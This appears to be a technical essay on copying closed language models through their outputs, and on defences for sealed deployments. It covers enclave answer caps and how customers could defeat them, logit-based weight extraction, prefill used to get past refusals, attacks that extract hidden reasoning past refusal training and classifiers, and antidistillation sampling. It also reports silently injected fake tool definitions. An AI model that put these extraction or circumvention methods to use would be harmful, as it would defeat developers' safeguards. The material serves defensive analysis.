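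Test scores don't reveal the source either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS notes that this could be because programming skill is easier to copy, or because companies with limited computing power concentrate on the skills that sell. A lag of several months doesn't settle the question, because a company needs time to collect answers, train, test and release, so even a perfect copy would appear months after its teacher. By then the teacher's developer may have a better model, and the copy will look like a failure next to it.

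Developers can run comparisons on their own models. For its November report, OpenAI started from one pretrained student model and gave it training data from a teacher model working on programming and defensive security. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other also learned from the exact reasoning traces. After fine-tuning, the version with exact traces generally did better on security tests. After further reinforcement learning, it led only when both versions could use the most computing power tested, and it trailed at lower levels, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). This comparison measures the extra value of exact traces. Measuring the value of the visible answers would require a student trained without a teacher.

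A natural experiment almost happened in autumn 2026. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the amount of data copiers collected by 90% to 99%. If Chinese companies had lost most of their supply, their next models might have shown how much they needed it. But according to the sources in the October reports, the restrictions pushed the companies to OpenAI's models instead, so their supply may never have stopped.

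### What carries over to a sealed customer

A customer with a sealed model can collect the volume of output needed much more easily than the campaigns did. The example server could generate as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning data contains in about a week. Copiers of hosted models usually pay more for the same amount of text, although the US agencies say these copiers cut the cost by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. They also have to keep replacing banned accounts, which a customer with a sealed model doesn't have to do.

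Anthropic's claimed success in cutting off the data also depends on tools that aren't available in a sealed deployment. Anthropic bans accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting, and looks for coordinated patterns across many accounts. A customer with a sealed deployment has a single, legitimate account. Developers already have a similarly limited view of how their models are used through cloud providers. CNAS cites a promise by Amazon's cloud service not to share users' prompts and answers with the companies whose models it hosts.

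The customer has a narrower choice of teachers. The companies in the US agencies' lists allegedly drew on several developers' models and on new releases as they appeared, in MiniMax's case within a day. A customer with a sealed model has one teacher, in whatever version the developer has delivered. It can add open models, but those are available to everybody.

Its prompts will usually be worse too. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations on the same carefully written prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, and companies that used Claude to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A large company might find about as many useful prompts in a year's logs, but an AI company chooses its tasks to fill gaps in its own model, while an insurer has whatever its staff happened to ask. A government agency that runs one server for many departments would have a broader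 mix.

The accused companies also have more training skill than most customers. They build large models from scratch and employ people who know which data will help at which stage. Few banks or hospitals have such a team, and a customer that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a pile of answers may get the flat results that simple imitation gave in the experiments. But the customer can start from the accused companies' finished work, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released models with open weights. If their campaigns did transfer skills from US models, anyone who downloads their open models benefits.

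Copiers also have reason to want answers that other people collected through ordinary work. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop but that buying third parties' conversations is harder to prevent. The resellers that CNAS describes carry everyday requests for code, translation and drafting, and some of them can read the requests and answers. Copiers could train on these conversations even though the users weren't trying to copy a model, just as Vicuna's developers trained on conversations that people had shared online.

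A sealed customer accumulates the same kind of record on its own disks whenever its staff use the model. Even if it doesn't know how to train a model, it could sell the logs to a company that does. An employee with access could also sell them without the customer's knowledge. An assessor who considers only the customer's own training skill will therefore miss cases where someone else trains the student.

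## Limiting how many answers the model gives

The developer of a sealed model can't read the prompts or ban accounts, but every request goes through the developer's software inside the enclave, which can count answers and stop at a number the developer chose. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) describes this for image classifiers on a customer's computer, so that the provider can still charge by the query. The provider sets a threshold at installation, and the enclave counts queries and returns an error once the count passes the threshold.

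A fixed limit doesn't suit a customer who needs more answers. In a variant, the customer sends the provider a hash of each query, a short fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the content, and the enclave answers only after the provider signs the hash. This keeps the data private but requires a connection to the provider for every query.

A renewable allowance is a compromise. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works one out for AI chips, so that a regulator can cut off smuggled hardware. That design counts clock cycles. A version for a sealed model could count tokens:

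1. The developer signs a short message, the allowance, which names one machine, carries a serial number and grants a number of tokens.
2. The enclave's software checks the signature against a public key in its own code. It refuses an allowance for another machine or with a serial number it has already passed.
3. It adds the grant to a meter and subtracts tokens as the model writes.
4. At zero it waits for the next allowance.

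If a customer edits the code or the key, attestation will fail. The model need not stop when its remaining allowance of answers reaches zero. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or run at reduced capacity when a licence runs out. A hospital would want reduced capacity, but at a tenth of its speed the example server would still write 21,600 answers a day.

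### How a customer could get round the counter

**Restoring old state.** The meter has to survive a restart, so the enclave saves it, encrypted, on the customer's disk. The customer can't edit the file but can copy it, use up the allowance and put the old copy back to reset the meter. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old file is genuine.

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can go up but never down. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that the software raises the counter at each save and signs the saved data together with the new value. When the software reads the file back, it rejects the file if the signed value differs from the counter's.

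Early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves included such counters, but the newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. According to Burke and colleagues, TDX and SEV need a separate security chip, a hardware security module or an outside counter service instead. Intel confirms that SGX enclaves on server hardware can't use the component that supplied a counter and trusted time.

Counters are also slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds per update, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reported 13 updates a second. The example server finishes about 2.5 long answers a second, so it could update the counter after each answer but not after each of 10,000 tokens. The counters in common security chips also wear out fairly quickly, according to *CRISP* (2024).

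The software can instead subtract tokens in blocks of a million, which takes one update every 100 seconds. It should subtract each block before the model uses it. Otherwise a customer could crash the machine just before each save and get the latest answers without having them counted.

A strict counter also rejects the backup that an honest customer restores after a disk failure. Burke and colleagues built a system that permits approved restores and records them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. For a sealed model, the developer should approve the restores, because a customer who could approve its own might falsely report a disk failure whenever its allowance ran low.

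**Running several machines.** A customer could start two copies of the enclave from one saved state and use the full allowance on each. Petrie proposes tying each licence to a device identity that is very hard to change. A network address is unsuitable because an operator can fake network resources in software, as *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) points out. Two virtual machines on one server would share the server's identity, so they also need to share one counter.

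**No connection to the developer.** Petrie suggests that the owner of air-gapped chips could email the chips' identities to the regulator and get signed licences back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also suggests delivering licences on physical media. Renewing licences in these ways is slow, so the developer would probably grant large allowances, which the customer could stockpile. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

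An expiry date would limit stockpiling too, but the enclave would need a clock that the customer can't set back. Some cloud companies use a remote time source, according to Intel, but an air-gapped site can't reach one. Without such a clock, a customer who uses its allowance sparingly can keep the model running long after the developer wants to withdraw it.

A stolen signing key would let the customer write its own allowances, so Petrie suggests requiring several signatures. A route to the model that skips the meter, such as a forgotten test interface, would defeat the scheme. These are ordinary engineering problems, and a careful developer could probably solve most of them, but choosing how many answers to allow is harder.

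### Setting the cap

Ordinary use, ten busy hours each weekday, takes up about 30% of the example server's capacity. By the throughput formula, that is 64,800 answers a day on average, or about 23.7 million a year, which is more than the just over 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted in the three campaigns together. The table shows what different yearly caps would mean for this customer.

| Yearly cap | Share of ordinary use | Ordinary use reaches it after | What a copier could collect |
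|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.5 days | Slightly less than the 114,000 traces that raised a small student's average from 21 to 34 |
| 1.2 million | 5% | 19 days | As many traces as raised it to 60 |
| 16 million | 68% | 8 months | About as many exchanges as all three campaigns |
| 23.7 million | 100% | 1 year | Whatever share of ordinary use it can divert |
| 29.6 million | 125% | Never | 5.9 million answers on top of ordinary use |

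A cap on answers barely restricts a copier unless it is so low that it stops the product within days or weeks. No developer would sell a server with no room for growth, and a cap 25% above the customer's ordinary use would let a copier collect 16,200 extra answers a day, or a million in two months. Even with no room for growth, a customer could collect a million answers in about ten months by giving 5% of its ordinary use to copying.

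The comparison with the campaigns is weaker when measured in tokens. At 4,000 tokens an answer, a year of ordinary use comes to 95 billion tokens, below Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion for the campaigns. But eight B200s at the same 30% load would generate about 560 billion tokens a year. If the developer caps requests, a copier can pack several questions into one, but a cap on tokens falls most heavily on customers who run long agentic tasks.

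A daily cap works no better than a yearly one, because it has to allow for the busiest day, which is 90,000 answers in this example. A copier who uses that full allowance only on Saturdays and Sundays can still collect over nine million answers a year.

The cap also limits queries, but the customer would run out of useful prompts first. The large company in the earlier estimate had about 50,000 useful prompts, and this customer's ordinary use is more than 400 times that. Even if the developer cut the customer's queries by 90%, it could still send far more queries than it has useful prompts. Using the answers already in its logs takes no extra queries, and if one in a hundred is useful for training, the logs gain 237,000 useful answers a year.

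### Why limits work better on hosted services

On a hosted service, a limit per account works against a copier with a single account. Diao and colleagues argue that such a copier has to send requests so fast that the provider can easily spot and restrict the account. Copiers therefore spread their requests over many accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged 700 prompts each. An employee who sends ten prompts every working day reaches that total in 14 weeks, so a limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop ordinary customers. Copiers can also disguise the source of their requests. Libon and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers that hid their origin.

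Diao and colleagues propose a defence that makes extra accounts less useful. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. Their system gives similar questions from different accounts the same random numbers, so the accounts collect overlapping answers. Each account on its own still receives normal, independent answers.

Suppose a copier has $K$ accounts and each sends $T$ queries. In the simplest version of their analysis, the bound on the student's generalisation gap, the difference between its error on the training data and on new data, changes as follows:

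$$\text{normal sampling: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}} \qquad \text{linked accounts: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

A copier with 100 accounts loses a factor of ten, but with one account the two expressions are equal and the defence has no effect. A sealed customer has one account, and its $T$ is as large as the server allows.

Limits per person could still protect an honest customer from a dishonest employee. Someone who normally sends ten prompts a day would hardly notice a cap of 100, which would limit an employee trying to copy the model to 25,000 answers in a working year. But the customer issues the access credentials, so these limits work only if the customer wants them to.

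### Limits designed to stop weight theft

Other researchers have proposed output limits to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* relies on the enormous size of weight files. If a data centre can send out less data than the weights contain, an attacker who controls its computers still can't send the whole file.

The post considers a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for every person on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in all. A second, weaker model would predict the strong model's text, so the data centre would need to send only what the weak model got wrong. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights, and at an optimistic 0.1 bits they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the weights. Compression got below 1 bit per token in a small experiment, but according to the post, it probably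 wouldn't reach 0.1 without further measures. The post gives the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft by anyone who doesn't physically break in.

This kind of limit would be far too loose to stop distillation of a sealed model. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes. At 1 bit per token, its answers would reach that size after 5.4 trillion tokens, which the example server would need 17 years at full speed to generate. That is 1.3 billion long answers, over a thousand times as many as in the largest OpenThoughts collection.

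A thief needs the whole file, so the file's size determines how much data has to leave. A copier starts from an open model, so the number of answers it needs depends on what that model still has to learn. If the sealed model were ten times larger, the limit against theft would allow ten times as much text, but nothing suggests that the copier would need ten times as many answers. Redwood's scheme even relies on distillation to train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and it keeps a copy of the weak model outside the protected area. This is acceptable, according to the post, because the developer would choose a weak model whose theft wouldn't worry it much.

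In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a check for thieves who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The check recomputes how likely the model was to produce each token, because hidden data makes the text deviate from what the model would have written. They estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The check would not catch distillation, because the copier wants the model's genuine answers.

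### Other things a developer could limit

A developer could instead limit particular kinds of use, or change the machine or the licence length. The figures below are based on the same server and the 50,000 useful prompts.

| Limit | Budget it restricts | Effect on a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per topic | Query budget, within that topic | Could hold a copier to a few thousand answers on a subject the customer rarely needs |
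| Cap on near-duplicate prompts | Query budget, by preventing repeats | Sixteen answers to each prompt fall to one, or from 800,000 answers to 50,000 |
| Cap on machine-generated prompts | Data budget | Removes invented tasks but leaves the customer's own |
| Cap on total output over a three-year licence | Query budget | Has to allow at least 71 million answers |
| Machine half as fast | Query budget per day | A million answers in idle hours take 13 days instead of 7 |
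| Licence of 90 days | Query budget, and the time to gather prompts | Still allows 13.7 million answers in idle hours |

A cap on answers about one topic looks most useful when the dangerous skill isn't part of the customer's work. An insurer would hardly notice a limit of 5,000 chemistry answers a year, and a student model trained on so few would probably learn little chemistry. A chemistry laboratory couldn't accept that limit. The enclave would also need a program that sorts prompts by topic, which a copier could try to fool by disguising its questions.

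A cap on near-duplicate questions would keep a copier from collecting many answers to the same hard prompt. But a copier can reword its questions, so the enclave has to compare meanings, and it will also flag claims handlers who paste different cases into the same form. The comparison also takes time. Hanzlik and colleagues ran a detector that checks each new query against about 3,000 earlier ones, which took 35 milliseconds for small images and 2.2 seconds for larger ones. Their enclave had only 90 megabytes of usable memory, so a modern one should be faster.

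Limits on machine-generated prompts would also restrict legitimate agents, which write many of their own prompts as they work. A smaller machine makes employees wait during the day but is still free for copying at night, and software updates can recover much of the lost speed. A shorter licence helps the developer withdraw the model, but it would have to last less than a week to keep the number of answers collected in idle hours below a million.

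## Choosing what each answer shows

Limits on the number of answers fail mainly because an honest customer needs more answers than a copier does. The developer can also remove items from the interface profile, so that a copier learns less from each answer. Removing any item makes the service less useful to honest users, and for some items this loss is much greater than the protection gained.

### Token probabilities

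Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and a student can learn more from these than from the text alone. If a teacher describes a tumour as "benign", the text contains only that word, while the probabilities might be 60% for "benign" and 35% for "malignant". Developers can also use the teacher's probabilities to score a student's own attempts token by token, and the 16 most likely tokens were enough to guide a small student this way.

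They can also expose weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling. That layer turns a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

Here $W$ is the layer's table of weights. It has $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the model's width. $V$ is in the tens of thousands or more, and $d$ is much smaller. Each list of scores has $V$ entries, but the lists for different prompts can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Someone with enough of these lists can find $d$ and then work out $W$ up to a change of coordinates.

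For two older models, ada and babbage, the method cost under $20 and gave widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the method harder to use.

A sealed model that returned detailed probabilities could leak some of its weights, such as its last layer, through its answers, however good the hardware. An unlimited licence would remove the cost of trying to extract them. The last layer alone is not enough to run the model.

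Honest customers lose a measure of the model's confidence when a provider hides probabilities. A bank that sorts messages into ten categories, for example, can use probabilities to send uncertain cases to a person. In 2024, OpenAI's chat service returned probabilities for up to 20 likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

### The start of the answer and the sampling settings

Some services let the user write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Programmers use this to force a format, for example by starting the reply with the opening bracket of a data file. A copier can use it to have the teacher continue a student's half-finished attempt, which produces training examples that start where the student goes wrong. It can also get past a refusal, because a model is more likely to comply when its reply already begins that way.

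Anthropic offered this feature for years and dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The change has little effect on distillation, since a copier can still paste a half-finished solution into an ordinary prompt and ask the model to complete it. It probably does more for safety than against copying.

The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it gives nearly the same answer every time. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that students trained on answers at a temperature of one did only marginally better than students trained at zero. Giving the teacher eight attempts at each question and keeping one correct answer added about a point of accuracy. Giving it 32 or 64 attempts worked slightly worse than eight.

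Removing the temperature setting would do little to stop a copier, because answers at the default temperature usually vary. A copier who wants sixteen different answers to a hard question can ask it sixteen times. A developer could prevent that by fixing the temperature at zero, but the copier could reword the question, and people who use the model for drafting would lose variety. OpenAI fixed the temperature at its default on its first reasoning models in 2024, with few consequences for most users.

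### Reasoning traces

In the experiments on small student models, reasoning traces accounted for much of the gain in mathematics. Honest customers want traces so that an engineer can see where a long calculation went wrong, or an auditor can have a record of how the model reached a recommendation, although a trace isn't always a faithful account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full trace and offer a summary.

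OpenAI's November comparison of two student models tested the effect of withholding part of each answer. OpenAI trained both models on harmless work but measured their hacking skill, to find out whether such work could pass on abilities useful in an attack.

After reinforcement learning, the student trained on exact traces kept its lead only at the largest inference budget, Asianet Newsable's term for the computing power a model may use while it answers. This may be because a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only when the budget is large enough.

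OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. That's a fair reading at the largest budget, which matters most for hard attacks because a serious attacker would let the model think for as long as it needed. At the smaller budgets, hiding the traces didn't help the developer. OpenAI also ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to keep its traces secret.

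### Keeping a hidden trace hidden

Hiding reasoning traces works only if users can't get the model to reveal them. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in July 2026, and that the companies have since fixed the flaw. In October, OpenAI fixed another flaw, which a security firm had found in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

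OpenAI has tested its improved defences with automated attacks that adapt to the system's replies. The figures combine results from six attacking models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% success | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% success | 0.9% |

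OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning. It also added classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and outputs, including data the model passes to tools. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. If a user rewrites an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' traces.

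Anthropic has taken similar steps. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use its trace. Some customers had to adapt their software. Anthropic now charges for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated probing expensive.

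Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims a 90% to 99% cut in copied data. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic describes this as a cut in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so copiers may still have collected just as many ordinary answers.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from what users can see

A copier may not need the real reasoning trace. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a helper model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary, then trained student models on the invented traces. The scores below come from the version of the paper that targets the 17 March 2026 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

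The students are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The target answered 10,000 questions. JEEBench contains problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The strong helper was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the weak helper on traces from a 1.5-billion-weight student of R1. All scores are percentages.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
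|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces rebuilt from both, strong helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers only, strong helper | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| Traces rebuilt from both, weak helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
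| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

Hiding the traces works against a copier who trains on the answers and summaries unmodified. Training this way lowered the Qwen student's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 19.8%. A bank or hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model on its logs might make the model worse.

A more skilled copier does better. With the strong helper, the Qwen student rose from 28.3% to 43.7% on JEEBench, closing 27% of the gap to GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 85.1%. But training on R1's own traces, which anyone can generate, gave the Qwen student the same score and the Llama student a higher one. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so this copier did not need the closed model.

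The weak helper is closer to the case that worries a developer, in which the target is far ahead of anything the copier already has. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces. But the student scored 28.3% before this training, so the rebuilt traces added only 3.3 points. The Llama student gained 0.2 points.

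Training on more questions improved mathematics scores. With the strong helper, increasing the number from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the Qwen student from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH-500, and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Programming scores didn't improve. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen student scored 28.9% both before and after training on 10,000 rebuilt traces, and the Llama student fell from 13.1% to 10.0%.

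Summaries seem to help a copier more when its helper is weak. In a second test, with R1 as the target and the weak helper, the Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench with summaries and 29.7% without them. With the strong helper, it scored 37.1% with summaries and 33.2% without them. A developer therefore has more reason to withhold summaries if its model is well ahead of the open ones than if it is level with them.

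### What reinforcement learning does to these defences

Javaheri and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing defences too early. A serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, after which a defence that had looked effective may make no difference.

They tested this with a simpler way of rebuilding traces, using a small public model with no special training as the helper. After distillation alone, a 3-billion-weight Llama student did worse when trained on rebuilt traces than on real ones. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder mathematics tests. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, for which they had real traces to compare. This probably also applies to Gemini Flash 3.6, the third commercial model they tested, but they had no real traces from it.

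A measure called pass@k helps to explain this. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A student with a 2% chance of solving a problem looks unable to solve it when given one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful attempt more likely next time. If the chance is zero, there is never a success to reward. Distillation tends to raise the chance of many solutions a little, including ones the student would never have found, and reinforcement learning then makes them reliable. A rebuilt trace only has to be good enough for the distillation step.

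*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends judging defences by this ceiling instead of by the student's first attempt. A developer who trains a trial copy to test an interface would therefore give the copy many attempts at each problem, or run the reinforcement learning before comparing scores.

Javaheri and colleagues' results also show how much the teacher added in the first place. These are average scores on three mathematics tests.

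| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

The last two columns differ by 0.5 to 6.8 points, and the Qwen students gained almost nothing from the teacher. A copier with no access to the teacher could still do the reinforcement learning, so even a perfect defence would have lowered the copier's score by at most 6.8 points in these tests.

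This evidence comes from small students and mathematics problems with checkable answers. In fields where no program can check the work, reinforcement learning is harder and the teacher's text may matter more. The teachers were only moderately capable, and a model far ahead of the student might have more to teach it. OpenAI's study also found, on different tasks, that exact traces lost most of their advantage after reinforcement learning, which makes the result more believable.

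### Tool calls and final answers

A tool call is a short instruction from the model to another program, for example to search a database, run a command or edit a file. A record of tool calls shows a student how to break a long task into steps and what to do when a step fails. The Frontier Model Forum lists agentic coding and tool use among the common targets of copying, and says copiers want to reproduce how a model solves whole tasks as well as how it reasons. Most of the traffic in Anthropic's February report served the same purpose.

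The developer can't hide tool calls, because the customer's systems have to carry them out. Hosted services return tool calls in readable form for the same reason. A database can't run an encrypted query it has no key for, and no security team would let a model send its servers commands that nobody could read. Only tools that run entirely inside the enclave, such as a calculator or a code sandbox, can stay hidden.

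Javaheri and colleagues expect rebuilt traces to work for long tasks too, since the model produces many visible outputs along the way, but they haven't tested this. In the small experiment on software repositories, training on file edits alone worked better than training on every action, so hiding the intermediate steps might not hinder a copier much.

Final answers have to stay readable because they are the product. They can also contain most of the reasoning, because a user can ask for a worked solution. According to the Forum, copiers submit their own reasoning and ask the model to improve it, or ask it to explain in detail how it marked an answer. A teacher preparing an exam might make both requests for legitimate reasons.

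A developer could make the model give shorter answers with fewer steps. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A copier might send the same request, and a proof with missing steps is no use to either of them. Customers of a hosted service would move to a competitor if they got such answers. A customer with a sealed model has already bought the server, but would be just as dissatisfied.

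Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject is more promising. Anthropic doesn't let Claude Fable 5 answer cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite the company's report that this stopped a rival from copying those skills. Like a cap per topic, this suits only customers who don't need the skill for their own work, so it wouldn't suit a security firm.

### What the enclave can enforce

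Attestation covers the interface settings too, so a customer can't switch token probabilities back on. Hosted services send an encrypted copy of the reasoning to the user's computer for efficiency, but a sealed server can keep the reasoning in the enclave's memory and delete it when the conversation ends. This leaves no copy on the customer's disks that a later flaw could expose.

These are reasonable defaults for a sealed model, with the cases that justify a different choice:

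| Item | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Off | A customer that sorts documents can have a rough score, such as high, medium or low |
| User-supplied start | Off | A setting that fixes the output format covers most legitimate uses |
| Sampling settings | The developer's default | A regulated customer may need the same answer to the same question every time |
| Full reasoning traces | Off | They do little harm if an open model of equal ability already shows its own |
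| Reasoning summaries | On | Off if the model is far ahead of open ones in a skill that worries the developer |
| Tool calls | On | None, apart from tools that run inside the enclave |
| Final answers | On | Refuse dangerous subjects that the customer doesn't need |

Some information, such as the length of a hidden reasoning trace, leaks whatever the settings. Zhang and colleagues worked out the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden traces from the token counts that OpenAI reports for billing, and found that a typical trace was about four times as long as its summary. A customer with its own server can estimate the length by timing the server. The length shows which questions were hard for the model, and those are often the most useful for training, but it doesn't reveal the reasoning itself.

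Sealing also gives a copier unlimited attempts to extract the reasoning. Suppose each request independently has the 0.9% chance of success that OpenAI measured. Getting one trace for each of 50,000 useful prompts would then take about 5.6 million requests, or 26 days on the example server. A hosted service would probably ban the account long before then. The attempts may not be independent, and the copier may need fewer of them, since someone who finds an attack that works can keep using it.

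Classifiers have a drawback too, because they can block innocent requests. Anthropic says its own wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. On the example server, where ordinary use is 64,800 answers a day, that could still mean up to 65 wrongly blocked requests a day, and the developer couldn't read the prompts to find out which blocked requests were innocent.

### Updating the defences offline

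OpenAI and Anthropic can improve their hosted defences within days of seeing a new attack. The developer of a sealed model doesn't see the attacks, so it has to learn about them from its hosted service or from outside researchers, and then get the fix to the customer.

Someone has to carry the update into an air-gapped site. The developer signs the new software, and the site's key server needs a new list of known-good fingerprints that includes the new version and omits the old one. If the old fingerprint stays on the list, the customer can keep running the flawed version. A customer that wants to copy the model has good reason to delay the update, and so does an honest customer that wants to avoid interruptions to its work.

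If the developer makes each new token allowance work only with the latest version, the customer has to install the update before its current tokens run out. This works better with small allowances, but they are inconvenient at a site with no connection.

Updates to interface rules and classifiers are comparatively small. Training the model itself to refuse a new kind of request changes its weights, so the update for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is another 671 gigabytes unless the developer can put the change into a small set of added weights.

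Even an update released the morning after a flaw is published might come too late. A customer can prepare 50,000 useful prompts in advance and wait for a flaw that lets them read the traces. They would then need the example server for less than six hours. A developer who depends on hidden reasoning to protect a sealed model should assume that the customer will eventually see some of it.

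## Altering answers so that they teach less

A developer can also leave the answers visible but change how the model writes them, so that another model trained on them learns less. Researchers call this antidistillation. Ideally, the customer still gets a correct answer, and only the steps leading to it become poor training material. But honest users read the same text as the copier, so the defence also gives them more wrong answers, stranger wording or steps that are harder to follow.

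Anthropic seems to have used the idea commercially. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, its programming tool, which showed that the service silently added invented tool definitions to users' sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. Most of the research, however, is about altering reasoning traces.

### Antidistillation sampling

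A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) raise the probabilities of the tokens that would most harm a student model trained on them. The developer can't know which student a copier will use, so the method estimates the harm with a smaller stand-in model.

The obvious way to find the bonus is to train the stand-in briefly on each candidate token and measure whether its error on some task goes up. With tens of thousands of candidates at every step, that would be hopelessly slow. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

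1. Before the model goes into service, the developer works out which tiny change to the stand-in's weights would raise its error on the task fastest.
2. The developer saves two copies of the stand-in, a "worse" one moved slightly in that direction and a "better" one moved the opposite way.
3. At each step of an answer, both copies compute their probabilities. A token that the worse copy rates higher gets a bonus, and a token that the better copy rates higher gets a penalty.

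The shortcut relies on a symmetry. For very small steps, the amount by which training on a token raises the error is proportional to the amount by which a step towards higher error raises the token's log probability. The rule for choosing a token $v$ is then

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{better}}(v)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad P(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

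Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the move, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the model writes normally. Suppose the temperature is one and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "hmm" 30% and everything else 10%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for "hmm" and 0 for the rest, "hmm" rises to 54% and "so" falls to 40%. A token with a probability near zero stays unlikely even with the bonus, so the answers remain mostly sensible.

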